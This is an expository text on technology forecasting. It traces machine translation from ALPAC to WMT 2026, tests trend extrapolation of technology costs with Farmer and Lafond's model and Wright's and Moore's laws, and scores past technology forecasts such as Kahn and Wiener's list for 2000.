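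The first clear exception to ALPAC's forecast was Météo, a Canadian system with the narrow task of translating weather bulletins from English into French. From 1977 it did this with few corrections, because bulletins use a small vocabulary and repeat the same constructions. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put free translation of web pages online. The results were often clumsy, but they let people get the gist of pages they would never have paid anyone to translate.

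ALPAC had not considered such readers. Hutchins notes that it looked only at the American government's need for Russian documents. This was much the same mistake Hartree made when he counted the calculations that scientists already needed. By 2016 Google was translating more than 100 billion words a day. At the $16 per 1,000 English words that the Joint Publications Research Service charged in the 1960s, that would have cost $1.6 billion a day. ALPAC had estimated that the United States spent about $22 million a year on translation.

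Victor Yngve of MIT gave the committee a better long-range forecast. He agreed that machine translation was useless at the time without an editor, but he was convinced that it would one day be feasible. He expected it to be economical by then because computers were advancing so fast. He gave no date because nobody could tell how long it would take to find the missing knowledge.

### Learning from translated text

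In the late 1980s a group at IBM stopped writing rules and let a computer learn from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that maximised

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is the probability that someone would write e in English, which the program learned from English text. The second is the probability that f is the French version of e, which it learned from the paired records without a linguist telling it which words went together. A reviewer of the group's 1988 paper objected that by 1950 researchers had universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken. Bar-Hillel had also warned against statistics in 1960, partly because he doubted that anyone could count word frequencies cheaply and reliably enough. Cheap computing and digital text removed that difficulty.

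IBM researchers also introduced the measure that gave the field its trend line. BLEU, published in 2002, compares a system's output with a human translation called the reference:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. B is a penalty for output that is too short. People usually multiply the result by 100.

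Suppose the reference is "the box was in the playpen" and a system writes "the box was in the biro". The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, and the fourth root of that, multiplied by 100, gives a BLEU score of 76. A system that writes "the playpen contained the box" has the meaning right but scores 0, because it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference. Researchers calculate BLEU over thousands of words, which evens out some of these distortions. But the score measures resemblance to one particular translation, and a mistake as absurd as the one in Bar-Hillel's example lowers it no more than any other wrong word in the same place.

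Neural networks replaced statistical translation systems between about 2014 and 2017. On a standard English–German test, the best statistical system of 2014 scored 20.7, Google's neural system scored 26.3 in 2016, and Google's transformer scored 28.4 in 2017. Extending the 2014–2016 gain in a straight line would have given a forecast of 31.9 for 2018, and assuming no change after 2016 would have given 26.3. A system from Facebook and Google scored 35.0 that year. The trend forecast was closer, although the 2018 system was trained on extra text, which makes the comparison a little uneven.

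None of these scores measures how close a system was to a human translator. A chess forecaster could find the champion's level on the rating scale, but no BLEU score marks human level, and an excellent translation can score poorly because it differs from the reference translation. Google therefore also asked people to rate single sentences from 0 to 6. From English into Spanish, its old statistical system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese into English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. The switch to a neural system had closed 87% of the gap with human translators for English into Spanish and 60% for Chinese into English.

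### Claims of human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had achieved *human parity* in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of machine and human translations. This definition is weak because almost any difference is statistically insignificant with few enough ratings, but they had collected thousands.

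The strongest replies concerned what the raters had seen. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators some of the same texts. The translators had no significant preference between the human and machine versions when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but when they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version in 52% of cases and the machine's in 37%. A system that translates sentence by sentence can render a name or a pronoun differently each time it occurs, and a rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice the inconsistency. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that half of the "Chinese" test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and the human translators did better than the machine on sentences originally written in Chinese.

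Similar claims followed for translation from English into Czech and German. Then Markus Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to mark every error in the context of whole documents, with heavier penalties for serious errors. The translators clearly ranked human translations above those of the best 2020 systems, which less expert raters had rated as equal to or better than human ones. Microsoft's result was progress on single sentences, but it did not meet Bar-Hillel's standard, the work of a qualified translator.

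### Two forecasts with dates

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when a machine would translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but untrained in translation. The median answer was eight years, or 2024. Large language models reached roughly that level in 2023 or 2024, so the forecast was about right, though the standard was much lower than Bar-Hillel's. A forecast that assumed no change would have been wrong, and nobody could have predicted the date from BLEU scores.

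The researchers may have been right partly by luck, because the systems that fulfilled their forecast had not yet been invented. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 learned to predict the next word from text that was about 93% English, and its ability to translate was a by-product. The relevant trend was the growing size of language models, which few people working on translation were then following. Bar-Hillel also did not foresee that such models could overcome his objection without anyone writing them an encyclopedia. They learned enough about boxes and playpens from ordinary text to translate his story correctly.

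The other forecast extends a measured trend in editing time. In 2022 the Italian company Translated reported that the average time professional translators spent checking and correcting each word of machine output had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds. The company estimated that even a perfect translation takes about 1 second a word to check, and expected editing of machine output to reach that speed in around five years.

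The date when average editing time reaches 1 second depends on the curve fitted to the two figures. A straight line gives 2027, and a constant percentage fall gives about 2031. If the time *above* 1 second shrinks by a constant percentage, which seems more natural for a quantity with a floor, the average is still 1.1 seconds in 2040 and never reaches 1 second. Editing time is a better measure than BLEU because it has a meaningful end point and translators notice the difference in their work. But it also falls when the editing software improves or customers accept rougher results.

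### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The main public test is the annual evaluation at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The titles of its recent findings, listed in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026), reflect the rise of large language models (LLMs). In 2023, LLMs were "Here but Not Quite There Yet". In 2024, the LLM era had arrived "but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and in 2025 it was "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The organisers chose harder texts in 2025 because the old ones no longer distinguished between the best systems.

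Entrants now often get better translations by using more computing power on each one. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had a language model write a series of candidate translations, used language models to compare them in pairs, and kept the overall winner. Methods like this make automatic scores harder to trust. The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that such scores may favour systems that use an automatic measure to choose among candidates, and they treated human evaluation as the official result.

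Human translation is also becoming harder to use as a fixed standard. For 2026, WMT (2026) encouraged its reference translators to start from machine output and planned no human references for many language pairs. It also widened the task, so systems can now lose marks for ignoring a glossary or using the wrong level of formality. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* used a language model to rank the 2026 entries, and placed large general-purpose systems near the top and small open models near the bottom in most of 21 language pairs. The ranking apparently favoured human translators who edited machine output over those who worked from scratch. The edited versions may have been more polished, or the language model may simply score translations higher when they stay close to the original's structure.

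Quality is much less even across languages. After a large expansion in 2024, Google Translate covered about 240 of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak. When Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 204 languages in 2023, it did worse than an older specialised system on 84% of them, mostly those with little text to learn from. Models have improved since, but the shortage of text remains. In 2026 WMT added Northern Sámi and two small languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. Systems are also weak on long specialist documents. By 2025 they had nearly reached the maximum score on some sentence-level terminology tests but still fell short on whole financial documents.

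Bar-Hillel ruled out literature first. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he wrote that translating a novel requires imagination, creative ability and knowledge of the author's life and society. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope of a machine doing this acceptably. In 2018, Antonio Toral and Andy Way tested a neural system that translated English novels into Catalan. Native speakers judged 17% to 34% of its sentences, depending on the book, to be as good as a professional translator's.

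In a 2025 paper, Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger compared published human translations with the output of newer systems, including GPT-4o. Professional translators who scored overall quality preferred the human version about 94% of the time, while students who marked individual errors preferred it only about 42% of the time. A flat, literal translation of a novel can contain very few errors, so a forecaster who relied on error counts would conclude that machines had already caught up with human translators.

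## Statistical tests of trend extrapolation on many technologies

Applying one rule to a long list of technologies and scoring every forecast is a fairer test than looking at a handful of famous cases. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of products ranging from computer memory to Japanese beer. They began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database whose compilers took whatever cost records they could find, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

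### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond assume that the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, and n(t) is a random yearly shock with mean zero and typical size K, the volatility. Earlier researchers usually drew a straight line through the logarithms and treated departures from it as temporary. If a shortage pushed a price up by 20%, they would expect the price to fall back to the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price and is 20% higher in every later year than it would have been without the shortage.

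To forecast a technology's cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes in log cost, multiply the average by τ, and add the result to the latest log cost. The average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, and the costs in between affect only the estimate of volatility. If a product cost $100 five years ago and costs $60 now, the average change over those five years is ln(0.6)/5, or about −0.10, and the forecast for five years from now is $36.

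### How fast the errors grow

A forecast like this can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive after the forecast date, and the forecaster has measured the drift imperfectly because past shocks are mixed into it. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is K² × A, where

A = τ + τ²/m

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds one more shock with variance K², which more past data cannot reduce. The second term comes from the error in the estimated drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the horizon τ equals the number of past changes m. With five past changes and a horizon of 20 years, A is 20 + 80 = 100, so the typical error is ten times the yearly volatility, and four-fifths of the squared error comes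 from the drift estimate. With 16 past changes, A falls to 45.

The table applies the formula to five-year forecasts with m = 5, so A = 10. It uses the drifts and volatilities that Farmer and Lafond estimated from each full series, and sets today's cost at 100. The last column gives the range within one standard deviation of the forecast, which should contain the outcome about two times in three.

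| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Forecast cost in five years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer memory | −0.45 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 3.2 to 35 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.1 to 21 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 61 | 38 to 97 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 90 | 70 to 117 |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | 192 | 96 to 384 |

The central forecast for memory is a 9.5-fold fall in cost, with a range from about 3-fold to 32-fold. For sequencing it is a 67-fold fall, with a range from about 5-fold to 920-fold. These ranges are very wide, but even the pessimistic end of each is a large improvement. Across the 53 technologies, those that improve faster are usually more volatile, with volatility rising by about three-quarters of a percentage point for each extra percentage point of yearly improvement.

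A forecaster in 2007 had seen little of this volatility in sequencing costs and so would have given a much narrower range. Costs soon fell far below that range.

### When the trend beats a forecast of no change

Farmer and Lafond do not compare their rule with a no-change forecast, but their model makes the comparison easy. Both forecasts miss the future shocks, which contribute K²τ to the expected squared error. The no-change forecast also misses the whole drift, which moves the logarithm of cost by μτ. The two expected squared errors are therefore

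- trend: K²τ + K²τ²/m
- no change: K²τ + μ²τ²

The first is smaller when μ² > K²/m. The horizon τ cancels out, so in this model a technology trend worth extrapolating one year ahead is also worth extrapolating twenty years ahead.

With m = 5, the drift must be larger than K/√5, or about 0.45 times the volatility. Computer memory passes easily, with a ratio of 0.45/0.38, or 1.18. Primary aluminium fails, with a ratio of 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. Its cost was falling, but five years of data give such a poor estimate of the fall that assuming no fall is safer. A forecaster with more than 16 past changes would do slightly better by following the trend.

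The size of the advantage does depend on the horizon. For memory, the no-change forecast has four times the expected squared error of the trend forecast at five years, and almost six times at twenty. If a technology has no drift, the trend forecast has 1 + τ/m times the expected squared error of the no-change forecast, or twice as much at five years and five times as much at twenty.

Between these cases, the best forecast in the model damps the trend by multiplying the measured drift by μ²/(μ² + K²/m), which is about 0.88 for memory and 0.24 for aluminium. This result also supports Armstrong's advice to damp uncertain trends, although nobody knows the true μ and K in advance.

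### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond scored 6,391 hindcasts, each based on five yearly changes and made for up to 20 years ahead. Because a 30% error is large for aluminium but small for computer memory, they divided each error by the volatility estimated from the same five changes before pooling the results.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if shocks were independent, even after allowing for the imprecision of estimating volatility from five changes. Farmer and Lafond conclude that shocks are positively *autocorrelated*, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. The fit is partly a result of their choosing the strength of the autocorrelation to match the errors, though a single value worked at nearly all twenty horizons. When they estimated the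 autocorrelation directly from the individual series, the average was much lower.

Autocorrelation makes a short run of good years less informative about the long-term rate. With the strength of autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond chose, the drift must be at least about 0.59 times the volatility, rather than 0.45, for extrapolating the trend to give the better forecast at long horizons. Memory, sequencing and solar modules still meet this threshold.

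Longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, up to the 16 changes that the data allowed. This suggests that most drifts were fairly stable, because old data would have made the forecasts worse if trends had broken often. At long horizons, however, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant for horizons up to 11 years, and few series were long enough to test it beyond that.

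One of their real forecasts can now be checked. In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt, and a continued fall of about 10% a year implied about $0.34 for 2023, in 2020 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual cost at about $0.26. The trend forecast was therefore 30% too high, while a no-change forecast would have been about 3.5 times the actual cost.

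### How the choice of technologies helped the trend

Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies in a way that favored extrapolation. They tested for improvement with a t-statistic, which equals the drift divided by the volatility, times the square root of the number of yearly changes. Almost the same quantity determines whether extrapolating the trend beats forecasting no change. A technology with 16 yearly changes passed their test if its ratio of drift to volatility was above about 0.34, so they had already removed most of the technologies on which extrapolation would lose. About fifty of the 53 also pass the 0.45 condition.

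They calculated this statistic from each full series, including the years the hindcasts then predicted. A forecaster in 1965 could not have known which products would still be getting cheaper in 1980. The hindcasts therefore show how large the errors are for a technology that keeps improving, but they are weaker evidence of how often a technology that has improved for five years will keep improving.

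The history in the sample is also narrow. Of the 53 series, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the chemical data stop around 1972 because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published that year. Many of these chemicals are made from oil, so their cost trends were most likely to break during the oil shock of 1973–74, which the test misses.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, say that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction has only offset the depletion of the easiest deposits. The cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide has not fallen in fifty years of commercial use. It is therefore sensible for a forecaster who knows nothing else about a technology to start by assuming that its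 cost will not change. A long record of steady improvement is a good reason to drop that assumption.

Farmer and Lafond excluded nuclear power because its cost had risen, by about 14% a year in their 20-year American series. But its ratio of drift to volatility is 0.59, so extrapolating the rise would have beaten a no-change forecast in their basic model. Forecasters who assumed that a new technology must get cheaper were ignoring this trend. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, which is worse than either extrapolation or a no-change forecast would suggest.

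### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters also disagree about what to extrapolate. In this literature, *Moore's law* means that a cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever the product. *Wright's law*, which the American engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, means that a cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things.

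In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, each with at least ten years of cost and production data. The rules included Moore's law, Wright's law, and one that uses only annual production, which is meant to capture the savings from large factories. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. The six rules did not include a no-change forecast.

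A rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. When a data series is short, an extra variable often fits noise in the past data.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), then eliminating t gives

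cost ∝ x^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. Suppose cumulative production grows by 30% a year and cost falls by 12% a year. Production then doubles every 2.6 years, and cost falls by 29% per doubling. As long as production keeps growing at that rate, both laws give the same forecast. If its growth slows to 10% a year, a doubling takes 7.3 years. Wright's law then implies that cost falls by only 4.5% a year, while Moore's law still implies 12%.

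*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* explains that Wright's law should do better when production has grown quickly in some periods and slowly in others, because a forecaster needs that variation to measure how cost responds to production. But cumulative production is a running total, so it tends to grow smoothly even when yearly output is erratic. In tests on 51 products, the two laws again performed similarly, even though Wright's law was given the true figures for future production.

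The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters more for decisions than for forecast accuracy. If Wright's law is causal, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law the price falls over time regardless of how much it buys. A correlation between production and price doesn't show that production lowers prices, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of production in the Second World War, when military orders rather than low prices drove output. It found that stimulating demand did reduce costs, but that a time trend predicted them about equally well.

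### Experts against extrapolation

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of expert forecasts against trend extrapolation. In an *expert elicitation*, researchers ask specialists for a central estimate of a future cost and a range around it. Meng and colleagues compared elicited forecasts with those of four statistical models, which extrapolated costs either over time or with production. They started each model at various past dates and checked all the forecasts against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

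They could do this for six energy technologies, which Tsai and colleagues list as solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear power and two kinds of electrolyser (which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen). The models' central forecasts were closer to the 2019 cost than the experts' were for five of the six. The models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

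Both methods were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. Where a method forecast a fall in cost but the actual fall was larger, a forecast of no change would have been even less accurate.

With only six technologies, the models would win at least five about 11% of the time even if the two methods were equally good and the results independent. The results were not independent, because the same policies affected several of the technologies at once. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases. The evidence on ranges is more persuasive, because studies of expert judgement often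 find overconfidence. Meng and colleagues also found that experts usually gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030.

The experts could draw on both past costs and unpublished laboratory results, and they combined these in their heads. The comparison therefore tested a simple rule that used only the historical record against an informal mixture of trends and present capabilities, not present capabilities alone. The simple rule performed better, but it cannot be used for a technology too new to have a record, where expert judgement may be the only source of forecasts.

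Wind power offers a second test. Within five years of a 2015 survey of wind experts, costs had fallen far more than the experts predicted. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that experts surveyed in 2020 forecast costs for 2050 that were 50% lower than the earlier forecasts. A simple extrapolation would also have missed much of this fall. According to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, the cost of onshore wind had recently fallen by 35 to 46% per doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate.

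### Asking experts better questions

In a 2021 paper, Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan proposed improving expert forecasts by combining specialists in a technology with people who understand markets, policy and adoption, and letting the two groups revise their judgements in turn. In a pilot study, forecasters who had read briefings on these wider factors gave wider ranges than those who had not. Wider ranges address the overconfidence that Meng and colleagues found, but they are an improvement only if they contain the outcome more often, which the pilot did not test.

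The other proposal is to ask experts about a technology's components instead of its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much engineers must customise it for each site. The researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to make heat), the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The experts already knew how cheap solar panels had become, which could have influenced their ratings.

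This method uses experts to describe the technology as it is now, which they can observe, and takes the rate of change from the records of other technologies. It could be especially useful for milestones such as a first commercial plant, after which a technology has a design but little cost history.

### Tests since 2022

Way and colleagues used Wright's law to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers from a series of past dates. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were already wide because the cost record was short and volatile.

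They also examined 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams that model the energy system and the economy together. The teams projected that the investment cost of a solar installation would fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected as much as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. If the 2010 cost is set at 100, the average projection for 2020 was 77 and the actual cost was 20. A fall of 10% a year, close to the long-term trend, would have given 35. The modellers did not intend these figures as forecasts, but governments use such models to plan climate policy.

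One reason for the errors was that many models contained a *floor cost*, a level the modellers assumed the cost of solar power could never fall below. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. The modellers had made much the same mistake as the chip engineers who took the limits of their lenses to be limits set by the laws of optics.

Another reason was old data. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 newer scenarios from 13 models, and found that 85% of the solar scenarios had higher costs than their central forecast. Some projected less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. When they corrected the starting costs, most scenarios roughly agreed with their forecast. The models' assumptions about the rate of progress had become reasonable, but their starting point was wrong, as Newcomb's was when he wrote about landing.

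Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour for the cost of wind power by splitting that cost into parts. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but foundations, installation and the other costs of building a wind farm have shown no lasting decline. They suggest that larger turbines are cheaper for the power they produce but harder to install. Extrapolating the total cost would miss the slowdown and floor that result when only some parts get cheaper. For example, if half of a cost falls by 4% a year and the other half stays constant, the total falls by 2% in the first year, then more and more slowly, and never drops below half its original level.

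For solar power, the cost of panels and the remaining costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so Baumgärtner and Farmer see no sign yet of a lower limit. They forecast about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law. Under Wright's law they forecast $12 to $15, because production cannot keep growing at its present rate. If it did, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

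Splitting a trend into parts worked for Moore in 1975, but it gives the forecaster more choices to get wrong. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 paper on electrolysers, shows that equally defensible ways of dividing the costs can produce very different forecasts from the same learning rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer had only two short series, one for solar and one for wind, which were not enough to test their global forecasts usefully, so they relied on the earlier tests across many technologies.

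The starting date chosen for a trend can matter just as much. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has closely followed Wright's law, but that progress sped up around 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing as it has since 2010. A forecaster who treated the last fifteen years as a temporary burst, like the one in sequencing, would expect a much smaller fall.

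### From costs to adoption

All these tests concern the cost of something people already make. They don't show whether extrapolation can predict a milestone, such as the first machine to do a new task, or how many people will use a product once it is cheap.

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated adoption, but warned that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. By extending solar energy's past growth, they projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In the International Energy Agency's most favourable scenario, solar panels would supply 16% of the world's *electricity* in 2050. Solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use. The extrapolation was therefore far too high, even though the same method had slightly underestimated how cheap the panels would become.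 The agency's scenario will probably be much too low, since solar's share of electricity has recently been doubling about every three years.

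## How people's technology forecasts have scored, and how people judge growth

Most technology forecasts predict that some machine or treatment will exist by a certain year, rather than what it will cost. The fairest way to score them is to use a complete list published before anyone knew the outcomes. This avoids the selection bias in famous blunders such as Newcomb's insect-carrying flyer, which make sceptics look worse than they were. Selection bias can also make professional futurists look better than they were. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed their records in 2022, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

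### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true) through "Okay" and "Not Yet" to "What?" (a baffling prediction). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, and so counted as accurate. Muehlhauser (2016) re-examined the exercise for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, and thought the method reasonable enough that there was little point in scoring the list again.

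In computers and communication, about 80% of the forecasts passed. In each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, health and defence, about half or fewer did. The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts to homes, and its worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright argues that accurate long-term forecasts were possible in computing and communication because both already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967.

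This is some evidence for trend extrapolation, but Albright was writing in 2002 and knew which trends had lasted. The British economist John Kay drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argues that anyone who had extended the past pace of change in transport, materials or medicines would have expected far more than happened, and he thinks this is how the Hudson Institute came to predict personal flying platforms and giant supersonic jets. In 1967, the aircraft speed record had recently passed 2,000 miles per hour, and a forecaster comparing the trends in aircraft speed and computing had little reason to trust one more than the other. Kay notes that even in computing, the institute expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central machine and did not foresee that they would own computers.

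Muehlhauser regrets that there is no baseline for the score, such as a 1967 poll of experts on the same 100 items. A no-change forecast, which answers "no" to every item, can serve as a crude baseline. It would have been right about 55% of the time, more often than Kahn and Wiener were, but only about 20% of the time in computers and communication.

Muehlhauser also thinks that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which could mean that they expected that many to come true or that they thought that many had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, for which they would have accepted even odds, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the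 main list were likelier than that. Such forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With 45% of the items having come true, giving every item 90% would have scored 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45, while someone who knew nothing and gave every item 50% would have scored 0.25.

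### Whether and when

Albright's panel judged only whether something had happened by 2000. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also looked at timing. They tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the forecast horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report the scoring rule and success rates. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. This allowed a two-year forecast to be off by about seven months and a twenty-year forecast by six years. Even with the wider margin, forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 38–39% for shorter ones.

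Fye et al. found that quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, but experts' forecasts were the most likely to have come true at all. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Chanute fits the conclusion about experts, since he was right about how people would fly but gave no date. The comparison is complicated because quantitative methods require historical records, and a technology with a long record is probably easier to forecast by any method. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but nothing in their data explained why.

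The study found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* instead reports the impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists are fairly good at predicting what will be feasible but often too optimistic about dates. Both could be true, because an event that still hasn't happened has no date to compare with the forecast. A count of early and late forecasts therefore tends to omit the most overoptimistic ones.

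### How much depends on the judges

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result for longer horizons. They took five works from 1991 to 2000 that described warfare in about 2020, one of them a novel, and extracted 81 statements about ground warfare technology. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, at least four per statement. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found much the same division.

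The score depends on what counts as success, and Kott and Perconti's data allow four answers for the same 81 statements.

| Rule for success | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Scored above half | 73% |
| Average of all scores, with partial credit | 76% |
| Scored half or more | 81% |
| Names a line of research that is still active and promising | 89% |

Even the first rule is lenient, because a technology counted if any developed country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally at any time up to 2020. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success. Fye et al. would count it as a failure, because the weapon came fifteen years early and their rule allows an error of only 30% of the 24-year horizon, or about seven years. The two studies' headline figures, 76% and 14%,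 are therefore weak evidence about whether the military forecasters were better.

Some of the statements were also easy to get right. A book published in 2000 predicted that a drone would carry a laser designator, but the US Air Force had already fitted one to a Predator in 1999. Other statements contradict each other, with one author expecting laser weapons on aircraft and another expecting none. The scoring was harsh in one respect, because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' qualifications, turning "X may be possible if research succeeds" into "X will be available".

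In a 30-year study of mental health care, 13 of 18 predictions were right. Nine of these were predictions that something would not happen, so the forecasters couldn't do well by saying yes to everything. Tossing a coin would give 13 or more right answers about 5% of the time, so the result is decent evidence of skill, though the list is small.

A list of forecasts can't show what the forecasters failed to think of, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of their own study and of the field. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) looked for such omissions in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, which checked a study of medical devices after five years. They found some, along with predicted advances that had not arrived, and blamed the experts' difficulty in separating a device's purpose from the device itself. The Hudson Institute's central computer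 looks like a similar mistake.

### Futurists and people who knew their subject

Luu's review is the best evidence against Albright's praise of trends. To avoid choosing the targets himself, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and he graded their predictions strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others were too vague to score. Luu then looked at people he remembered as being right. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% on nine predictions from 2004, and memos by Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s described the future of the internet with what Luu calls "uncanny accuracy", though without dates. Luu thinks the accurate forecasters understood their subject in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, most often exponential growth, to subjects they knew superficially.

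Most of Luu's examples are badly drawn trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. According to Luu, the actual annual rise was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Extending the measured American rate for a decade gives a gain of two years, which is close to what happened. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the speed of travel just as that trend was ending. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

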